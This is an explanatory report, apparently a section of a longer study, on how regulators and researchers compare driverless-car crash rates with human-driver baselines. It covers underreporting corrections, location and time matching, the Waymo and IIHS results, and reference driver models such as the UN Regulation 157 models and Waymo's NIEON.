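| Human injury crashes unreported | Multiplier | Corrected human rate | Fleet's rate of 2.4 compared with it |
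|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 20% higher |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4% lower |
| 32% | 1.47 | 2.94 | 18% lower |
| 45% | 1.82 | 3.64 | 34% lower |

Nobody knows how far the true share is from 32 per cent, because the estimate combines police and insurance data with a national telephone survey, which Waymo says makes a confidence interval hard to calculate. The property-damage estimate is no more certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another, citing the same NHTSA report for both. These imply multipliers of 2.5 and 3.3.

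A national estimate may also be wrong for a particular city. Waymo acknowledges evidence that reporting varies by place but applies the 32 per cent figure everywhere. Its corrected injury rate for human drivers is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Some of that difference could come from how readily people in each city call the police, and applying the same multiplier to both cities can't remove that part.

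RAVE recommends testing how much such choices affect the result and, where doubt remains, choosing the option that makes the ADS look less safe. Under that rule, the imaginary fleet would be compared with the uncorrected human rate of 2.0 and fail. Waymo makes no underreporting correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. If police records miss some of these crashes among human drivers, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage, which is the safer direction for a pass/fail test to err.

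Another approach is to remove the fleet's minor crashes instead of adding missing human ones. IIHS researchers read the operators' accounts of 736 public-road crashes and judged that people would normally have reported only 22 per cent of them, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. This avoids the multiplier but depends on judgement. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applied five definitions of a reportable crash to the same 828 incidents and got totals between 103 and 295. Its language model also classed 18 per cent of airbag crashes as unreportable because the operator's account never mentioned the airbag. *Rise of the machines* calls reading individual accounts unsustainable as fleets grow.

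### What the American crash reports can support

Most of this fleet data comes from the Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes if an ADS was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA issued the order to find safety defects. A run of similar crashes can lead to an investigation and then a recall without anyone knowing the crash rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that problems arise when people treat such records as if they were designed for comparing systems.

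Companies are hard to compare mainly because they don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. A company with 100 crashes could be safer than one with 20 if its vehicles had driven ten times as far. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, the only operator with available mileage data.

The files also need a lot of cleaning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* started with 3,773 filings and ended with 2,450 distinct crashes that fitted its scope. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while the former robotaxi company Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. A drop in reports after June 2025 could reflect the new $1,000 threshold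 instead of safer driving.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that the share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This can help engineers decide where to look for problems, but it doesn't establish that driverless cars have fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. The share would also be smaller if driverless cars had as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers and twice as many of every other kind.

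Some researchers replace the missing mileage with a type of crash that they assume the technology doesn't affect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses rear-end collisions. ADS vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas the human ratio was one to one. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues doubt that the method suits ADS, since a system that does all the driving can influence every kind of crash. The IIHS rates support this doubt, because other drivers ran into Waymo's cars less often per mile than into human-driven ones. In this case, though, the error is small and makes the ADS look slightly worse than it is.

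In an April 2026 letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised monthly mileage by location and for injury codes that match those in police records. An operator can currently decide whether outsiders can calculate its crash rate, and one with a poor record has little reason to help them. A regulator who adopts a crash-rate criterion should therefore require audited mileage data as a condition of the permit.

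### The RAVE checklist and a future standard

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist grew out of a two-day meeting in Washington in January 2024. Its fifteen authors come from universities, insurers, research institutes and industry, and seven of them worked for ADS developers: four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. They made fifteen recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results. Most of the specific items under these headings are "required" or "recommended", where they apply and the data allow.

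Studies must address differences in reporting, use the same units on both sides of the comparison, account for the main sources of uncertainty and state whether a human supervisor was present. Adjusting for differences in exposure, such as busier roads or later hours, is only recommended. That is a weak requirement for an adjustment that can change the result, although the human data it needs are often missing.

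Explaining why a study left out particular harms is also only recommended, so a developer could test six levels of severity in five cities and publish the most flattering combinations. As a stronger safeguard, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues suggest that researchers publish the benchmarks, the crash outcomes they will study and when they expect significant results, all before a fleet has driven many miles.

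The checklist has no pass mark for vehicles, so a study could follow every item and conclude that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. It has become a starting point for *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a draft technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO registered the project in January 2026, and it reached the working-draft stage in June. A technical specification ranks below a full ISO standard. The draft covers how to carry out and evaluate these studies, so regulators who adopt it will still have to choose the harm and the limit.

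## Choosing which human drivers to compare with

After measuring a fleet's crash rate, a tester has to choose which human drivers to compare it with. The same fleet can crash less often than the country's drivers as a whole but more often than sober drivers in its own city. There are five main groups of drivers to choose from.

| Human drivers | Question the comparison answers | Can testers count the crashes? | Can they count the miles? |
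|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the country | Is the fleet's record better than the national one? | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone on the same streets at the same hours | Does the fleet crash less than the traffic around it? | Yes, if reports give the place and time | By place, yes; by hour, only with extra traffic data |
| Drivers of new cars | Does it beat people who have recent safety features? | Yes, through insurance claims | Only with insurers' help |
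| Ride-hailing drivers | Is it safer than the taxi it replaces? | In a few places | Mostly private |
| Sober and attentive drivers | Does it drive as well as a person should? | Partly | No |

Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, distinguish status-quo comparisons from expectations comparisons. A status-quo comparison shows whether crashes would fall if the fleet replaced today's drivers, including drunk ones. Researchers have long judged automatic emergency braking this way. An expectations comparison shows whether the fleet drives as well as society thinks it should, and few people think drunk driving should set the standard. A regulator testing both aims of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act needs two baselines: all drivers for the road-safety aim, and a much more select group for the "careful and competent" aim.

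The national crash rate is the easiest to find, but it is a poor match for a taxi service that operates in a few cities. Agencies compile it to track national trends, and it combines freeways, city streets and rural roads. Scanlon and colleagues criticize researchers for continuing to judge local fleets against such averages. They recommend starting from the raw crash data, which a tester can filter by city, road class and vehicle type.

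For many passengers, the alternative to a driverless taxi is a taxi with a driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber's reports to a California regulator to make that comparison in San Francisco. Automated cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often per mile as ride-hailing drivers. But the public versions of the reports had gaps, and the true human rate was probably higher. The driverless cars also worked more at night, while Uber operated all day.

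Ride-hailing drivers are younger than the city's other drivers, are more often male and drive for longer, all of which raises their risk. They may therefore be an easier benchmark than the city's drivers as a whole. Waymo says it doesn't use this baseline because no public source gives both crashes and miles for ride-hailing across a wide range of crash severities. University of Michigan researchers produced a figure for San Francisco, but they needed private data from a fleet of rental cars.

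### Why nobody has a count of sober miles

To calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, a tester has to exclude other drivers' crashes from the numerator and their miles from the denominator. Crash records help somewhat in identifying the crashes that involved intoxication, but roadside traffic counts don't record whether drivers are sober, so they can't be used to work out how many miles to exclude.

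The effect of the missing miles depends on how common the impairment is. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and drunk drivers account for 25 of them. If drunk drivers drove 1 million of those miles, everyone else had 75 crashes in 99 million miles, or 0.76 per million. If they drove 5 million, the rate for everyone else is 0.79, a difference a tester could accept.

Distraction is harder to account for. Suppose distracted drivers account for 50 of the 100 crashes. If they drove 10 million of the miles, attentive drivers had 0.56 crashes per million miles. If they drove 40 million, attentive drivers had 0.83. A fleet with 0.7 would fail against the first estimate and pass against the second, and the tester can't tell from the crash reports which is right. A driver may also be distracted for only ten seconds of a journey, so the tester can't simply sort drivers into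 two groups.

A baseline of sober drivers should still include crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, because automated cars share the road with the same drunk people. Deleting every crash in which anyone was drunk would remove a risk from the baseline that the automated fleet still faces.

Scanlon and colleagues describe how the researcher Noah Goodall worked around the missing mileage. Goodall wanted the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Naturalistic studies, which record everyday driving, supplied estimates of how much riskier driving in general is than driving in that ideal state. Goodall then divided the overall crash rate by that ratio. If driving in general were 1.5 times as risky, for example, an overall rate of 3 crashes per million miles would become 2. The result depends on the accuracy of the ratio, and a ratio from one group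 of volunteers may not hold for a particular city at a particular hour. Waymo applies its own attentive-driver standard to simulated conflicts, which don't require mileage data.

### How place and hour move the baseline

Even a baseline that covers all drivers depends heavily on where they drive. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated the rate per mile at which passenger vehicles were in fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. The rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston. On surface streets alone, it was 8.4 times as high, according to *Not All Miles are Equal*, Waymo's blog post about the research.

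The post puts the national average for fatal crashes per mile at roughly three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A fleet in Boston could therefore have twice the local rate and still be a third below the national average, while a fleet in Memphis could have half the local rate and still be 50 per cent above it.

Road type also affects the comparison. Across the 50 areas, the fatal-crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways. A taxi service that stays off freeways would look less safe than it is if the human baseline included them, so both Waymo and IIHS exclude freeway crashes and miles from that baseline.

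Removing freeways still leaves differences between one neighbourhood and another. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles:

matched baseline = sum of (fleet miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total fleet miles.

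The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their miles across the map as the fleet does. Depending on crash severity, this adjustment raised the baseline by 10 to 47 per cent in San Francisco and by 12 to 20 per cent in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise.

The adjustment also changes as a service grows. In its early San Francisco tests, Waymo drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars moved toward denser districts, and the matched baseline rose to more than 30 per cent above the county rate, according to Scanlon and colleagues. A criterion that fixed the human rate at the start of testing would have been using the wrong figure within a few years.

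Time of day matters in the same way. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that the human crash rate between midnight and 3:59 am was 2.00 to 4.82 times the average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times the average on weekends. Humans drive only 1.5 per cent of their miles in those hours, but Waymo's share is about four times as large.

For example, human drivers in an imaginary city have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 8 overnight.

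| Share of miles driven overnight | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, like human drivers | 0.985 × 2 + 0.015 × 8 | 2.09 |
| 6%, like a late-night taxi fleet | 0.94 × 2 + 0.06 × 8 | 2.36 |

A fleet with the late-night pattern and 2.2 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 5 per cent above the ordinary average but 7 per cent below that of people driving at the same hours. The difference comes entirely from which human driving the fleet is compared with.

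In the past, researchers could seldom match driving by hour because public traffic figures are usually annual averages. Chen and colleagues could do so only for San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016, and it changed the baseline by −2 to +16 per cent. The later study added detailed traffic volumes from the data company Inrix and estimated that people who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall crash rate.

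Night driving is riskier partly because more of the drivers are drunk or tired, so matching by hour gives a late-night baseline with more of the people whom a "careful and competent" standard is meant to exclude. That baseline is appropriate for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety at 2 am. To test whether the fleet drives as well as a sober person, the tester would have to match the hour and then remove the drunk drivers, which requires knowing how many sober miles people drive at night.

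### Waymo's results and the independent study

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than its location-matched baseline predicts, a reduction of 82 per cent. The reduction was 95 per cent for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (about 3 instead of an expected 58), 93 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent for those that injured cyclists. At intersections, the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404, but the reduction in rear-end injury crashes was only 48 per cent.

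The IIHS study of July 2026, *Rise of the machines*, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counts 64 Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The results vary widely by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin.

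Most of the gap between 82 and 68 per cent comes from the harm that each figure counts. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS reduction is 81 per cent. But the two studies reach nearly the same percentage from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety page | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| IIHS | 0.28 | 1.49 |

The rates differ partly because Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, while IIHS excludes the fleet's minor crashes. A sceptic could mix the two methods and compare Waymo's fleet rate of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49. That comparison is unfair to the fleet, and the rates cover different periods, but it still shows Waymo with 55 per cent fewer injury crashes.

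The choice of human drivers matters most in San Francisco. This table compares injury crashes per million miles for the two human baselines. The figures in the middle column are multiplied by 0.68 to remove Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's baseline | Without the correction | IIHS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
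| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The close agreement in Phoenix and Los Angeles must be partly luck, since the studies cover different years and only Waymo weights its baseline toward the places where its cars drive. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is about three and a half times the IIHS one even without that weighting. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, but Waymo's cars drove mainly within San Francisco County. *Rise of the machines* defends the wider area as easy to define, and as reasonable because people drive throughout it. The county is the closer match for a criterion meant to compare driving on the same streets.

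The 35 per cent figure for San Francisco probably has another weakness, because some Californian police agencies pass on few or none of their reports of crashes without injuries, as Chen and colleagues note. In the IIHS data, 53 per cent of San Francisco's human crashes injured someone, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports explains some of that difference. Missing reports of minor crashes would also produce it, and would make San Francisco's human drivers look safer than they are. When only injury crashes count, Waymo's crash rate in the city is 76 per cent below that of human drivers in the IIHS data.

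Austin's result is based on only 2 crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 crashes over that distance, so with one crash fewer, the result would have been a 48 per cent reduction instead of a 4 per cent increase. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its own baseline.

The IIHS total also combines cities in proportions that don't match Waymo's. San Francisco accounted for 32 per cent of Waymo's miles but 12 per cent of the human drivers' miles. Weighting the four cities' human rates by Waymo's mileage lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, and the reduction in Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers changes only from 68 to 67 per cent.

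Neither headline figure accounts for the time of day. When Scanlon and colleagues matched both place and time over Waymo's first 127 million miles, they found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 90 per cent fewer serious or fatal ones. With reductions this large, moderate errors in the baseline change the result little. Raising the human rate by 13 per cent, as in the late-night example, would turn an 82 per cent reduction into 84 per cent, and the baseline would have to be more than five times too high to erase the reduction. For a fleet only slightly better than human drivers, though, the choice of matching could decide whether it passes.

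### Newer cars and Tesla's averages

Waymo's cars are modern, so part of their advantage over the average driver could come from the vehicle instead of the software. The Swiss Re researchers tested this with liability claims from more than 25 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison included only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

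Those percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. This gives a useful estimate of how much a new-car baseline raises the standard, though part of the difference may come from how the people who buy newer cars drive. A fleet that was only 10 per cent better than average would fail against the new-car baseline, while Waymo's reduction is large enough to pass against either.

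Insurance records can supply baselines that police records can't, but they may not show where people drove. Researchers in an earlier Swiss Re study used policyholders' home postcodes instead, weighting each postcode's claims by the miles Waymo drove there. This method works only if people's claims reflect the risks near home.

Tesla's comparisons are less closely matched. The company has published the miles between crashes for customers' cars using its driver-assistance software, alongside an average for American drivers. A person supervises that software, so the figures describe a human and a computer together, not an ADS. The cars are also newer than average, and the customers choose when to switch the software on.

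That last choice alone could make the software look safer. Suppose that surface streets have 2.3 times the crash rate of freeways and that Americans in general drive half their miles on each. If 90 per cent of the miles driven with the software were on freeways, the crash rate for those miles would be 32 per cent below the general average even if the software made no difference. A fair test would compare human drivers with the software on the same roads and in similar cars.

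Tesla's driverless taxis are even harder to assess. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes IIHS spokesman Joseph Young as saying that neither Tesla nor its rival Zoox has provided enough data on its driverless service to support any conclusion.

### The Bloomberg dispute

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, wrote that article for Bloomberg in January 2026, when Waymo had driven about 127 million driverless miles. He argued that even Waymo's record had not convinced independent experts, and that safer journeys might not mean fewer deaths.

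Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and had no raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location data. Anyone can download its mileage by map cell and the federal report number for each crash. The IIHS study six months later addressed part of Liu's complaint, because outside researchers chose the method and judged each crash. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale" the cars were safer than human drivers. Still, the mileage and the accounts of the crashes came from Waymo, and nobody has run the controlled experiments Liu wanted.

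Liu also objected that comparing Waymo with human driving in general was unfair because Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. That is a sound objection to a national average, but it has less force against Waymo's baseline or the IIHS one, since both exclude freeways. Some mismatch remains. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody can calculate how much this moves the baseline without human mileage for each speed limit.

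The article's most striking comparison came from Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, and weren't directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. This compares a few city fleets with the whole country, and counts fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for the country. Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion about its safety, and Waymo said the same about fatal crashes.

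Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, raised a different problem. Waymo's remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, and the public doesn't know how often. Waymo pointed to an outside audit of the programme by the German company TÜV SÜD. The crash rate is still correct, because it describes the cars and their remote staff together. But a regulator couldn't assume that the rate would hold if the company halved the number of helpers per car, so a criterion for staying in use should require the company to give notice of such changes.

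Zipper also warned that extra driving could outweigh a lower crash rate, for example if cars became 20 per cent safer but total driving grew by 30 per cent. Waymo replies that, with crash reductions above 80 per cent, it would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo's threshold is too low, because a fleet with 80 per cent fewer crashes per mile would have to drive five times the miles it replaced to cause as many crashes. This calculation holds only if the fleet's miles replace car journeys.

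Two responses to the IIHS study accepted its crash figures but disagreed about the human baseline. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of American state highway safety offices, complained that people expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objected to using the human record as a standard. It added that crash counts don't include taxis parking in bike lanes or blocking emergency vehicles, and cited a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

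Whether a car handled a crash well can depend on which human driver it is compared with. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car, causing minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes how Waymo's defenders argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, a comparison that favours the car. The safety researcher Phil Koopman asks instead whether a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down on seeing children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. By that standard, the car may have failed before the child appeared.

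The newsletter favours holding automated taxis to the standard people expect of professional drivers, but notes two difficulties. After any crash, someone can say that a careful driver would have gone more slowly, so no vehicle could ever be shown to meet the standard unless it is written down in advance. A stricter baseline can also delay a fleet that is already safer than the average driver, so that people who may be drunk or exhausted drive more miles in the meantime. The newsletter proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours, and a commitment from regulators not to treat a bad outcome elsewhere as automatically implying fault.

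One criterion could combine such rules with a crash-rate condition. The condition would use all drivers on the same streets as its baseline, because a regulator can count their crashes and most of their miles. The behaviour rules would be based on careful driving, which can't supply a crash rate because nobody can count careful drivers' miles.

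## Modelling a careful and competent driver

Testers can't isolate careful drivers in crash records, so they need another way to compare an ADS with one. Engineers can build a computer model that responds to danger the way a good driver would, or driving examiners can judge the vehicle much as they would judge a person. The UN's guidance allows both methods.

The two methods suit different parts of the legal phrase "careful and competent". *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving skill, which shows best in critical situations. A model that takes over once danger has appeared mainly tests competence, because much of careful driving happens earlier, such as when a driver slows down near a school or leaves room for a van that might pull out.

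### Replaying the same conflict

In the basic test, an engineer uses simulation to reconstruct a dangerous encounter, such as a car swerving into the lane ahead. The simulation runs once with the ADS driving and once with the driver model driving, and the other car makes the same movements both times. The comparison has four possible results.

| | Model avoids the crash | Model crashes |
|---|---|---|
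| ADS avoids the crash | The ADS matches the model | The ADS does better than the model |
| ADS crashes | The ADS fails | The crash counts as unpreventable |

The quality of the model matters because of the last cell. A model that reacts too slowly will crash in encounters where a careful person would not, and the ADS can then crash in them too without failing the test. An unrealistically quick model can make the ADS fail for crashes that no human driver could have avoided.

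### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2021, brought this kind of comparison into law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving within a motorway lane but may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. Some of its requirements are numerical. For example, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the one ahead, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must reduce risk at least as far as a competent and careful human driver could.

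The rule for cut-ins looks like pure physics, but it contains an implied driver. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, a presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give it as follows. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

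where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by that speed.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the implied driver covers 3.5 metres of the gap during a delay of 0.35 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres. The driver needs 11.8 metres in total, or 1.18 seconds at the closing speed. The system must therefore avoid a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but a crash with one that cuts in 11 metres ahead doesn't break the rule. The European Union's rule for fully automated vehicles has the same form but allows only 0.25 seconds for delays. Its limit at this speed is 1.08 seconds, so the system would have to avoid the car at 11 metres too.

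The delay is counted from when the other car is 30 centimetres over the line. An attentive driver would usually have seen the car moving sideways before then, so a delay of 0.35 seconds is more realistic for a person than it seems.

### The regulation's two simulated drivers

An annex to the regulation describes two driver models that authorities can use as guidance on which crashes are preventable. Both cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower vehicle. The careful-driver model came from a Japanese proposal. The other, the fuzzy safety model, grades danger by degree instead of using a single threshold. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model handles a cut-in.

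| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of danger | The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The predicted paths of the two cars suggest a collision |
| Response | Waits 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, then brakes if the time to collision is under 2 s | Calculates two risk scores between 0 and 1 and brakes in proportion |
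| Maximum braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² as a precaution, 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |
| Steering | None | None |

The careful-driver model takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. The regulation gives no reasons for these values, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background.

The fixed delay of 1.15 seconds makes the model slow in the most urgent cases. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.9 metres wide, its side starts 0.8 metres from the line. By the time the model is ready to brake, the car will be 0.15 metres across the line if it drifts over at 0.5 metres per second, but 1.3 metres across if it swerves at 1.5 metres per second.

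Ciuffo and colleagues liked the Japanese proposal's simplicity but criticised its lack of validation. They also objected that a limit based on human performance doesn't account for what better technology could do. They compared the proposal with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas from the Intel company Mobileye for the distances a vehicle must keep to stop in time. In simulated cut-ins, many more crashes were preventable under the formulas than under the Japanese model, while the regulation's 0.35-second rule gave almost the same results as the Japanese model. The researchers acknowledged that a limit based on physics can't show whether an ADS is statistically safer than people.

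### How real drivers compare

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. They reconstructed each encounter from video and radar, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

The careful-driver model braked in 34 of the 38 encounters. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of those 34, and a median of 0.5 seconds later across all 34. The model crashed in 3 encounters, while a simulated driver who did nothing crashed in 24. It therefore failed to prevent about one in eight of the crashes that would have happened without a response. In all three of its crashes, the other car was moving sideways fast, as expected given the model's fixed delay.

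The fuzzy model had no crashes, but it braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 encounters, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five it braked more than 2 seconds before the driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* had earlier applied both models to ordinary motorway traffic. According to Olleja and colleagues, the fuzzy model often braked in that traffic for cars that never left their lane.

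A sample of near-crashes makes the human drivers look better than they were, because it leaves out the encounters that ended in a crash. The effect is probably small here, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. The researchers also left out drivers who swerved instead of braking and events in which distraction contributed. However, two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, and the researchers believe the group was closer to average than to careful and competent. If so, the careful-driver model should have braked earlier than these drivers did, which makes its delays harder to defend.

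An authority that relied on the careful-driver model could approve a system that crashes where ordinary people don't. The fuzzy model's error is harder to judge. It brakes at another vehicle's first slight drift, so it may avoid a collision that no human driver would have avoided once that vehicle swerved, and so set a higher standard than the law requires. A system built to imitate it could also annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

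### NIEON and the onset of surprise

Waymo avoids the fixed delay by using a reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the road ahead, which no real person manages all the time. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a 2022 blog post, explains that the model starts timing the response when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. The response time then depends on how quickly the situation develops.

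If the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, the simulated driver is surprised at once and responds quickly. If a car waiting at a junction creeps forward, the driver may take longer to realise that it isn't going to stop, so the response is slower. In traditional laboratory experiments, people are told to react to a clear signal, such as a brake light. According to Waymo, reaction times measured that way are too long for fast-developing conflicts and too short for slow ones.

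*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, SAE, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's ADS in reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. The simulations put each driver in the position of the person responding to someone else's mistake.

| Across 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
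| Crashes remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo published these percentages in 2022 for the software it had at the time, so they don't describe its current system.

The difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the ADS is better. The paper reports that the ADS had the lower injury risk in every conflict, although the two must have tied where both avoided the crash. The ADS therefore prevented all ten of the crashes that NIEON prevented, plus two more. If the two were equally good in general, there would be a one in four chance that both crashes where their results differed would favour the ADS. It would take five such crashes, all favouring the ADS, to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The injury figures use the data better because they account for how hard each car hit. The ADS left 7 per cent of the original risk and NIEON left 16 per cent,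 but these figures still depend on a handful of crashes in one city.

The study provides some evidence that the ADS was not much worse than an attentive human at escaping this kind of danger. Like other behavioural tests, it can't measure a crash rate, and it doesn't cover conflicts that the ADS itself might start.

### What the model inherits from the ADS

NIEON also copies the ADS's behaviour, including its speed, up to the start of the conflict. This isolates the emergency response, but it means the comparison can't detect careless driving before the conflict.

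Suppose an ADS passes a school at 40 kilometres per hour and a child runs out 14 metres ahead. Assume the ADS reacts in 0.5 seconds, a human driver reacts in 0.7, and both brake at 7 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Speed on approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | 40 km/h | Hits the child at about 8 km/h |
| Model, starting at the ADS's speed | 40 km/h | Hits the child at about 22 km/h |
| Careful driver who had slowed down | 30 km/h | Stops about 3 metres short |

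The automated driving system performs better than the model, but a careful driver with slower reactions would not have hit the child. Koopman raised the same issue about the crash near the school in Santa Monica.

Inheritance can also hide good driving. In the earlier work on the Chandler crashes, Waymo reported that its ADS prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing to let another car turn. Those encounters never became conflicts, so they couldn't count in the ADS's favour when it was compared with NIEON. A criterion based on this comparison needs a separate condition on how the vehicle approaches places where danger is foreseeable.

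### The Reference Driver

NIEON concentrates on when a person would respond. Its successor, which Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology and introduced in 2026 as the Reference Driver, also models which manoeuvre the person would choose and how they would adjust it. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, base it on a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to minimise surprise. The simulation repeats a cycle many times during a conflict:

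1. The simulated driver estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from the size of its image and how fast that image grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
2. The model generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours paths that follow the rules of the road, until the vehicle's behaviour suggests otherwise.
3. If the current plan now looks likely to end badly, surprise builds up. The driver keeps to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
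4. The model then compares a limited number of new plans for braking, accelerating and steering. It scores them for collision risk, safety margins, lane position, loss of speed and harshness of control, with some credit for plans that would reduce uncertainty.
5. The driver starts the plan with the best score. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

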